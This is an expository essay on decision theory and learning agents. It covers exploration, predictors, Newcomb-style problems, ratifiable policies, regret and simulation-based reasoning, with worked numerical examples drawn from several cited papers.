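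The post at first exempts Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. A commenter replies that this method also randomises, and the author concedes that a suitable troll could target it.

This seems a fair defence against the troll. Learning what causes what relies on trying things at random, and we should not expect any learner to do well in an environment that punishes doing so. But the forgiveness example requires only a partner who cares whether you meant it, as people usually do, rather than a malicious troll.

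The post rejects exploration anyway because some acts are irreversible, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward close to the ground, or overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent that tries such an act with probability 0.005 in each round has a 99.3% chance of doing it at least once in 1,000 rounds. The post proposes that an agent should explore only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring, and should ask a human when it suspects an act is irreversible.

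### Errors that grow as exploration shrinks

*Musings on Exploration* also points out a problem that arises even when an agent's trials are perfectly representative. The ratio formula divides by the probability of the act, so if the agent's estimate of Cr(K and B) is off by δ, its estimate of Cr(K | B) is off by δ ÷ Cr(B). When the agent does B only by exploration, Cr(B) is proportional to ε, so the error grows in proportion to 1/ε.

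In the forgiveness example, suppose that a cooperator overestimates the probability of defecting and being forgiven by 0.001. Since it defects with probability 0.005, its estimate of the chance of forgiveness is 0.2 too high, and it rates defecting one unit too high. If ε were a tenth as large, the same error would shift the estimated chance by 2, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

If the error comes from having too few trials, the agent can wait for more. In 10,000 rounds, it defects by accident about 50 times when ε is 1%, and about five times when ε is 0.1%. But if the error comes from the approximations the agent uses to calculate probabilities, waiting may not help. A larger ε reduces the error but makes the agent take more bad and dangerous acts.

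### Predictors that cannot tell when the agent explores

The partner in the forgiveness example could tell an accident from a decision. A different problem arises when others predict the agent but can't foresee when it will explore. Before Kokotajlo's comment, Garrabrant had pointed out in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that an exploring agent may take an act either because it rates the act highest or because a random draw selected it. Garrabrant notes that the two cases may differ in how long the program runs and, more importantly, in how predictable the act is.

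In his example, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it also gets a much larger reward if a predictor expected it to take the $5. The predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, so it can't foresee exploration. Suppose the reward is $1,000 and the agent nearly always takes the $5, which gets it $1,005. When it explores by taking the $10, the predictor has still expected the $5, so the agent gets $1,010. The agent therefore learns to take the $10. The predictor then learns to expect this, and the agent gets only $10. If the agent now explores by taking the $5, it gets only $5, so it has no reason to return to taking the $5.

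Garrabrant describes the same process in a prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that starts out cooperating with an imitator learns to defect because the imitator can't foresee the agent's accidental defections.

A causal decision theorist would deny that the trials misstate anything here, because once the prediction has been made, taking the $10 is worth $5 more. The trials leave out only the fact that a policy of taking the $5 earns $1,005 a round. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the agent should be choosing an act or a policy. The forgiveness example raises no such dispute, because there the agent is wrong about what a deliberate defection would cause.

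One proposed remedy is early exploration, in which the agent does its random trials at an early stage of its reasoning that is simple enough for the predictor to reproduce. If the early stage selects the $5, the predictor foresees this and provides the reward, so the trial shows the result of taking the $5 predictably. But the later stages of the agent's reasoning can reproduce the early stage too. The agent then knows which act was selected, so the other act has a probability of zero, and the agent must again divide zero by zero to evaluate it.

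A perfect predictor can also prevent the agent from ever trying an act in a particular situation. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski considers a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The small box contains $100. The predictor puts $1,000 in the large box only if it foresees that you will leave the small one when you see the large one full. The predictor also foresees your random draws, so it leaves the large box empty if the next draw would make you take both. However much you explore, you never take both boxes when both are full, so your estimate of what this would be worth can be absurdly low or high without any trial to correct it.

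### Reinforcement learners and ratifiable policies

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how ordinary learning programs behave in such situations. Its motivating example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the results will probably favour careful driving. But once people know that these cars always drive carefully, they may cut in front of them more often, which slows the journeys and removes some of the safety benefit. The daily trials don't measure how other drivers would respond to a policy of always driving carefully.

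In the environments they consider, the reward for an act can depend on the agent's current policy as well as on the act itself. The agents keep a running estimate of how much each act pays and usually take the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees only the odds. If the agent takes one box with probability p, taking one box is worth 10p and taking both is worth 10p + 5. Taking both is always worth 5 more, but an agent that always takes one box averages 10, and an agent that always takes both averages 5. (If the predictor instead foresaw the act itself with a fixed accuracy, the reward would depend only on the act, and ordinary methods would apply.)

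Their main theorem concerns agents that come to take only the acts they rate highest, and whose ratings become accurate if the policy settles. If such an agent's policy settles, it must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the agent takes is at least as good as any alternative, given that policy. Otherwise the agent would eventually rate some other act higher, and its policy would change. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can therefore settle only on taking both boxes, which is the worst policy available.

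This result depends on exploration. Bell and colleagues also prove a weaker theorem for agents that may stop trying some acts. When their policy settles, the acts they still take must be equally good, but an act they no longer take could be better. Any policy of always taking the same act meets this condition, so an agent that stopped exploring early enough could settle on taking one box and never notice that taking both would have paid 5 more. The trials are accurate, but the agent would earn more here without them.

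A ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards vary continuously with the policy, but an agent may be unable to reach it. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that takes its highest-rated act with probability 1 − ε never has even odds once ε is small, so its policy never settles. A softmax agent can do better because the probability it gives each act rises with its estimate of that act's reward. The lower a parameter called the temperature, the more strongly the agent favours the best-rated act. However, Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. They prove that a softmax agent with a slowly falling temperature almost surely never settles there, because near that policy its estimates shift its policy away.

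An agent whose policy never settles may keep taking several acts, each in a positive share of rounds in the long run. If the agent mostly takes one act at any given time and explores less and less, each of these acts must give the same average reward when the agent always takes it.

This has an odd consequence for the two-box game, which Bell and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose that the host foresees the agent's odds in each round and puts the $100 in B with the same probability as the agent opens A. Always opening A pays $10 and always opening B pays nothing, so the agent cannot keep opening each box in a positive share of rounds. It also cannot settle on B, because opening A by exploration would then pay about $110. If the share of rounds in which it opens each box converges, it must open A in nearly every round.

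B still repeatedly tempts the agent. Opening B through exploration pays about $100, because the host expects A, whereas opening it deliberately pays almost nothing. If the agent rates each box by its average payoff so far, it returns to A when its rating of B falls to about $10, after roughly nine deliberate openings of B for each exploratory one. The same mechanism operates in the forgiveness example. The agent averages about $10 a round, although it would get $55 if it could settle on odds of 11/20.

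The simulations mostly agree with the theorems. In an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, and surviving in either city is worth 10. Going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time is both the ratifiable policy and the best one. Softmax agents reliably found it if the temperature fell slowly enough. Bell and colleagues ran at least 20,000 simulations for each rate of cooling they tested.

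They also tried rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that picks its moves with the same probabilities as the agent, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. None of the agents they show settled, and those with a fixed ε of 0.01 swung between moves for longer and longer periods. They suspect that agents of these kinds never settle in this game, but they have no proof and show only five runs for each kind.

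These are very small problems, and Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend only partly on an agent's policy. The theorems are stronger evidence than the simulations because they cover several standard learning methods. But they describe only long-run behaviour and don't show how much a real learner would lose before then.

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) let the environment simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. They argue that an agent must reflect on its own behaviour to do well on average across many such environments, and propose measuring this capacity for self-reflection by testing agents in them.

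Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that rates whole policies by the worst outcome it considers possible. They tested it on a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque box if the predictor expects one-boxing. Taking one box is the better policy when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and the agent always chose the better policy. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and they say it had nothing to learn in this test. Their result therefore doesn't show how an agent could learn a policy's value from its own trials.

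### Demski's defence of exploration

Demski agreed with Kokotajlo's objection but still thought exploration revealed something important. He compared it with a decision theory in which an agent looks for proofs about what each act leads to. Such an agent behaves like the limit of exploring agents as ε goes to zero. It never explores, but in some nonstandard models (unintended interpretations) of its axioms, it takes the other act. Demski therefore suggested that exploration may be a simple form of something deeper about how to reason about acts one won't take. As he acknowledges, the analogy seems to work only for agents that already know the structure of the problem.

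His other defence is about learning. *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 1)* describes doors of a certain shade of red that may hide monsters able to destroy the universe. An agent can learn little from outside about whether the monsters exist, and if they don't, opening the doors would sometimes be useful. An agent that explores will eventually open one, but without exploring it may never learn to do as well as it could. Demski thinks no account of conditional probability can remove this choice. He contrasts the doors with the five-and-ten problem, where Taylor's method of limits lets an agent take the $10 without ever trying the $5.

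Demski adds that Taylor's method still involves exploration, because an agent that uses it relies on calculations about an endless series of other agents, each exploring less than the one before. The agent itself never explores, so it differs systematically from all the agents it learns from. Demski suspects that someone could exploit this difference, though he gives no example. One example might be a partner who forgives only accidental defections, if the agents in the series defect mainly by accident.

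*Musings on Exploration* predicts that a sufficiently capable agent would rewrite its own program to remove the exploration. A commenter replies that an agent would keep it if it recognised that exploration was useful. That depends on whether the agent can tell which of its trials are informative. In the forgiveness example, a cooperator that examined its record would find that trying defection had yielded 4.5 on average, and would conclude that it was learning something valuable from its trials. To find out what deliberate defection yields, it would have to adopt defection as its policy for a while and see how the partner responded.

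## Judging the whole policy instead of the single act

An agent that knows how others would respond to each policy it might have can choose between the policies without trying them out. It can work out what others would predict or do under each one, then adopt the policy with the highest expected utility.

Policy evaluation calculates U(M | M), the quantity used earlier for randomised acts. This is the worth of odds M to someone who has settled on M. The ratifiability test compares it with U(B | M), the worth of switching to B when others have already responded to M. Policy evaluation compares it with U(N | N), the worth of having settled on different odds N and getting the response to N. The best available policy can therefore fail to be ratifiable.

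### The two-box game again

Let p be the probability that you open A. Against an act predictor, your policy is worth $10p, so you should open A for certain, as EDT also recommends. This method avoids the loop that troubles a causal decision theorist, because you don't evaluate box B as if you had already settled on A.

The host who foresees only your odds puts the money in A if p is below 11/20, and in B if p is above it. Your policy is then worth 110p below 11/20 and 10p + 100(1 − p) above it:

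| Probability of opening A | Where the $100 is | Worth of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A | $27.50 |
| 0.50 | A | $55.00 |
| 0.54 | A | $59.40 |
| 0.549 | A | $60.39 |
| 0.55 | the host draws | $55.00 |
| 0.56 | B | $49.60 |
| 0.75 | B | $32.50 |
| 1 | B | $10.00 |

Setting p at 0.54 earns $4.40 more than the ratifiable value of 11/20. As p approaches 11/20 from below, the policy's worth rises towards $60.50 but never reaches that amount, because the host changes his behaviour at 11/20. So there is no best policy, just as there is no largest number below 1. This is awkward for a theory on which you should adopt the best policy, but it makes little practical difference, since setting p at 0.5499 comes within about a cent of the limit.

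If the host's behaviour does not jump, there is a best policy. Suppose he puts the money in A with probability 1 − p. Your policy is then worth

110p(1 − p) + 10p² + 100p(1 − p) = 210p − 200p²,

which is highest at p = 0.525, where it is $55.125. The ratifiable odds are still 11/20 and earn $55, so against this host, insisting on ratifiability costs you only 12.5 cents.

Judged as a policy, randomising can still beat always opening A when the predictor can sometimes foresee the draw. Suppose, as before, that the predictor foresees the result with probability r and otherwise behaves like the host who switches at 11/20. Odds of 0.54 are then worth 59.4 − 54r dollars, which is more than the $10 from always opening A as long as r is below about 0.91. This is true even though no randomised act is ratifiable in this game once r is above zero.

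### When randomising is the best policy in Newcomb's problem

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, measures a decision theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker could get a whole population to follow it, through education for example. He includes theories that tell people to randomise. In Newcomb's problem, let s be the probability of taking both boxes, and let q(s) be the chance that the predictor expects both when people follow those odds. With the usual amounts of money, the average payoff is

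1,000s + 1,000,000 × (1 − q(s)).

Raising s a little gains $1,000 per unit of s but loses $1,000,000 times the slope of q. If the slope is always below 1/1,000, everyone should take both boxes, and if it is always above 1/1,000, everyone should take one. Otherwise, according to Sjölander, the best theory is the randomised one where the slope is exactly 1/1,000.

This last claim holds only where the slope of q is rising, because a point where gains and losses balance can also be the worst point. Suppose the predictor runs two simulations of you, whose draws are independent of yours and of each other's, and leaves the opaque box empty only if both simulations take both boxes. Then q(s) = s², and the slope is 1/1,000 at s = 0.0005. This policy averages $1,000,000.25, which is better than always taking one box. If the predictor instead leaves the box empty when either simulation takes both boxes,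 then q(s) = 2s − s², and the slope is 1/1,000 at s = 0.9995. This policy averages $999.75, which is less than you would get from either pure act.

Neal's case with three imperfect simulations contains both kinds of point. The predictor fills the opaque box if at least two simulations take one box, so q(s) = 3s² − 2s³. Its slope is 1/1,000 when s is about 0.00017, the policy that beat a certain million by eight cents, and when s is about 0.99983, the worst policy available, which averages about $999.92.

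Randomising would gain more in Neal's case if the predictor ran more simulations. If it ran five and went by the majority, the opaque box would be empty only if at least three of them took both boxes. The best policy would then be to take both boxes about 0.58% of the time, for an average gain of about $3.87 over always taking only the opaque box.

### Could the chooser be a simulation?

A causal decision theorist will object that the predictor has already acted, so it makes no sense to let the prediction vary with the policy. One reply is that the chooser might be the simulation that the predictor is running, so her choice might cause the prediction.

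Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this idea can go. The *ex ante* optimal policy is the one that looks best in advance, before the agent finds itself in the problem. In Newcomb's problem, suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real participant or the simulation, and you want the real participant to do well. If you are the simulation, taking one box puts the million in the real box. If you are the real participant, taking one box costs $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

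0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500,

and you can reach this verdict by purely causal reasoning.

With a predictor that is right 75% of the time, it is less obvious how likely you are to be a simulation. Cooper and colleagues imagine that the predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, and if it lands tails, the predictor simulates you and follows the simulation's choice. You then make one choice on heads and two on tails. They divide their credence in proportion to the expected number of choices of each kind, which gives 1/3 each to being the real participant after heads, the real participant after tails, and the simulation. Taking one box is then better by about $332,667.

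The same reasoning works in the two-box game if the host runs one simulation, with its own separate draw, and puts the $100 in the box that the simulation leaves unopened. (This application is not theirs.) The money is then in A with probability 1 − p, as with the second host above. If you are the real player, opening A is better than opening B by 110 − 200p. If you are the simulation, opening A sends the money to B, and the real player averages 10p + 100(1 − p), while opening B sends the money to A, and she averages 110p. Opening A is therefore better by 100 − 200p. If you give each role a credence of 1/2, the average advantage of A is 105 − 200p, which is zero at p = 0.525. Policy evaluation gives the same odds, which are now ratifiable too.

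This agreement holds more generally. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when everything that depends on an agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent, the best policy is always ratifiable under CDT with these credences. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to twins and predictors that respond to the policy in more complicated ways. They prove that a policy is ratifiable in this sense exactly when its expected utility does not slope upward in the direction of any pure act, a condition the best policy always meets.

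So can the worst one. In their main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice and forgets the first decision before making the second. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

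F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave like this if, before each decision, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and did what the majority did with probability 5/6, and the opposite with probability 1/6. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives a credence of 6/7 to being a simulation. Three policies are ratifiable:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her expected utility |
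|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best of all her policies, and the middle one is the worst. Skyrms's rounds of deliberation would move her away from 0.36 if she started anywhere else. If she started below it, she would end up always defecting, which is stable but not the best policy. Similarly, always taking both boxes is ratifiable in Neal's case, because if everyone else takes both, your one vote cannot produce a majority for one box.

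A fixed number of simulations can produce only certain polynomial responses to a policy. In a second version of the example, Theodora cooperates each time with a probability equal to the square root of 0.8p + 0.1, which is not a polynomial and so cannot be produced this way. Cooper and colleagues show that the simulations need only match the effect of small changes in the policy's probabilities. They then drop the simulations and let the agent's credence in being some part of its environment depend on how strongly that part responds to its policy. Whenever the response is smooth, the best policy is ratifiable. In the second version, the best policy is to cooperate for certain, and Dorothea can reach it with a credence of 1/6 in being herself and 5/6 in being Theodora.

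A credence of 5/6 is hard to accept as an ordinary belief about who one is. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps you should treat something as a copy of yourself if it will act exactly as you do, but Theodora doesn't act exactly as Dorothea does. Their method also allows infinitely many other weights, which would change Dorothea's credences without changing which policies are ratifiable. The credences therefore seem to be partly a device for getting the right answer. The case for them is much stronger when the predictor runs simulations.

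Cooper and colleagues prove that this method has limits. If the environment's response can be discontinuous, then in some problems no reasonable theory of this kind makes the best policy ratifiable. They call a theory reasonable, roughly, if it has the agent give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that never arises.

The draws of the different copies also have to be independent. A version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's box seller, who predicts the buyer by simulating her, shows why. The seller offers two boxes for $1 each and puts $3 in the one the simulation doesn't buy, or in a random box if it buys neither. If the buyer and the simulation draw separately, the best policy is to buy a box at random, which earns 50 cents on average. If their draws always match, the buyer always gets an empty box, so the best policy is to buy nothing.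 But this policy is not ratifiable. A buyer who expects to buy nothing thinks each box has an even chance of holding the $3. If she is real, she would gain 50 cents on average by buying one. If she is the simulation, she has no preference, because the real buyer is not going to buy anything. She therefore prefers to buy as long as she gives some credence to being real.

A simulation that shares your draws is an act predictor, and in the two-box game it recreates the original loop. Suppose you are sure that you will open A, and think you may be the simulation. If you are real, the money is in B, so switching to B gains $90. If you are the simulation, switching to B puts the money in A, which the real player is about to open, so she gains $100. Switching looks better either way. If you are sure of B instead, switching to A gains $110 if you are real and $100 if you are the simulation. Policy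 evaluation still recommends A, but believing that you may be a simulation doesn't let a causal decision theorist accept that recommendation.

### Minimising regret

Researchers who study learning from repeated choices often judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more the best single option would have earned than the agent did. They commonly require average regret to fall to zero over time. A deterministic agent cannot meet this requirement against an opponent that rewards whichever option the agent doesn't take, but an agent able to randomise independently of the opponent can.

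Oesterheld and colleagues refuse to make this a requirement of rationality, because it can favour the worse policy. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem without boxes. If the agent chooses option 1 with probability p, option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more than that:

| Probability of option 1 | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
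| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The average reward rises with p all the way to 1, but so does regret, which is p²/4. An agent that minimises regret therefore never takes option 1 and gets a third of the reward it could. Its regret is zero only because its policy makes both options equally poor. If option 2 gave exactly the same reward as option 1, regret would be zero for every policy, so minimising it would give no reason to prefer the policy with three times the reward.

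In the two-box game with the host who switches at 11/20, the ratifiable odds have zero regret and earn $55. Opening A with probability 0.54 earns more, $59.40, but has a regret of $50.60 because opening A outright would have paid $110. For a single choice, regret is the same quantity as the margin used earlier to compare degrees of ratifiability, so this example also counts against choosing the act with the smallest margin.

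A follower of CDT can fairly reply that she could have had the $50.60, and that it is strange to praise a policy for creating an opportunity that it then wastes. But she can't use the opportunity every time, because the host puts the money in B if she is the kind of person who would use it.

Another reason Oesterheld and colleagues do not build randomisation into their theory is that they can imagine agents that cannot randomise independently, and they find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on such situations being rare. They do think that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice, because an adversary who wanted to foresee the result would need the program's code, the exact state of the machine and any unpredictable inputs, such as a video stream.

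Oesterheld and colleagues show that their agents, which keep testing rules for choosing, learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, whereas Bell and colleagues' learners could settle only on taking both. The results differ because the predictors foresee different things. The proof for the one-boxing agents assumes that taking one box pays well whenever they do it, so the predictor has to foresee their tests as well as their settled choices. Bell and colleagues' predictor foresaw only the probability of each choice, so the box held little when a learner occasionally tried taking just one.

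### What would change with the policy

Policy evaluation lets predictions vary with the policy, but it is not always clear that they would. Sjölander measures this variation as Δ, the chance that the predictor expects people to take both boxes when they follow CDT minus the chance that it expects this when they follow EDT. In Newcomb's problem, a population of EDT followers gets more money than one of CDT followers if Δ is above 1/1,000, and less if it is below.

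A predictor can be accurate even if Δ is zero. Neal describes one that sorts people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predicts that each person will do what most people in the category have done before. If 90% of a category take both boxes, the predictor can leave the opaque box empty for everyone in it and be right 90% of the time. A member who adopts a policy of taking one box still has the same blood pressure and education, so the box is empty and she gets nothing. Neal argues that people facing realistic predictors of this kind should take both boxes.

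By contrast, a predictor that studies how people reason would notice if they started to reason differently. The usual description of Newcomb's problem gives only the predictor's accuracy, so we cannot tell from it whether the predictor works this way.

Two ways of evaluating a policy can give different results. Sjölander evaluates a policy by what would happen if someone imposed it. Cooper and colleagues define the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility on the supposition that the agent has it, so a policy can count as evidence about things it doesn't influence. They point out that this matters if the predictor works from a person's genes. Learning that you have a policy of taking one box is good news about your genes, but no commitment you make can change them. A causal decision theorist who chooses a policy after her birth will therefore still choose to take both boxes.

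Evidential and causal assessments of a policy can differ greatly, as they do in the version of Joyce's shooting case where 30% of people have the lesion. If a policy of shooting is as strong a sign of the lesion as shooting itself, then the policy is worth −5 on the supposition that you have it, and you should refrain. If someone imposed the policy on everyone, the shooters would be no more likely than other people to have the lesion, and shooting would be worth 4. Anyone who proposes to judge policies instead of acts still has to choose between evidential and causal versions of the proposal.

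The causal version is less controversial, but it leaves CDT mostly intact. Sjölander proves that if people's beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects them only through the acts it leads to, CDT does at least as well as any theory that has everyone do the same thing. It can lose to such a theory only when others respond to the way people decide, as some predictors do. Even then, a causal decision theorist can accept that a policy-maker should teach people to take one box, and still hold that someone facing two filled boxes should take both. Likewise, in the two-box game, the same theorist would pay up to $4.40, before the host examined her, for a device that bound her to odds of 0.54 instead of 11/20. Once he has filled the boxes, she sees no reason to stick to those odds.

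Even when others do respond to the policy, you need to know how they respond. The figure of $59.40 assumes that the host switches boxes at 0.55. If he switches at 0.53 instead, the money is in B when you choose odds of 0.54, and you average $51.40. With a fair coin you don't need to know where he switches, because you average $55 wherever an odds predictor puts the money. Compared with the coin, choosing 0.54 gains you $4.40 if he switches at 0.55 and loses you $3.60 if he switches at 0.53.

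The forgiveness example raises the same difficulty. The agent there made a mistake by relying on its accidental defections. Evaluating the whole policy avoids this mistake only if the agent already knows how the partner treats deliberate defections.

### Carrying out the policy

A policy that was best in advance can require an act that looks clearly wrong when you have to carry it out. If you open A with probability 0.54, the draw selects B 46% of the time, and you then get nothing even though you knew the $100 was in A. You have to bind yourself to the draw or be resolute about following it, as does a follower of EDT who chooses these odds.

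Policy evaluation is more demanding when you can see the money. In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, a policy of leaving the small box when the large one is full earns $1,000, whereas a policy of taking both earns $100. Under policy evaluation, you should therefore leave the $100 you can see, even though taking it would no longer affect the $1,000. According to Neal, supporters of both EDT and CDT widely hold that it is rational to take both boxes when they are transparent. Policy evaluation is thus more demanding than EDT, under which you can use what you have seen.

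In XOR blackmail, you save money by ignoring the latest evidence. Policy evaluation recommends refusing to pay, as CDT does, because a policy of paying costs far more on average and prevents nothing. A causal decision theorist who has adopted the policy of refusing does not want to abandon it when the letter comes, but a follower of EDT does.
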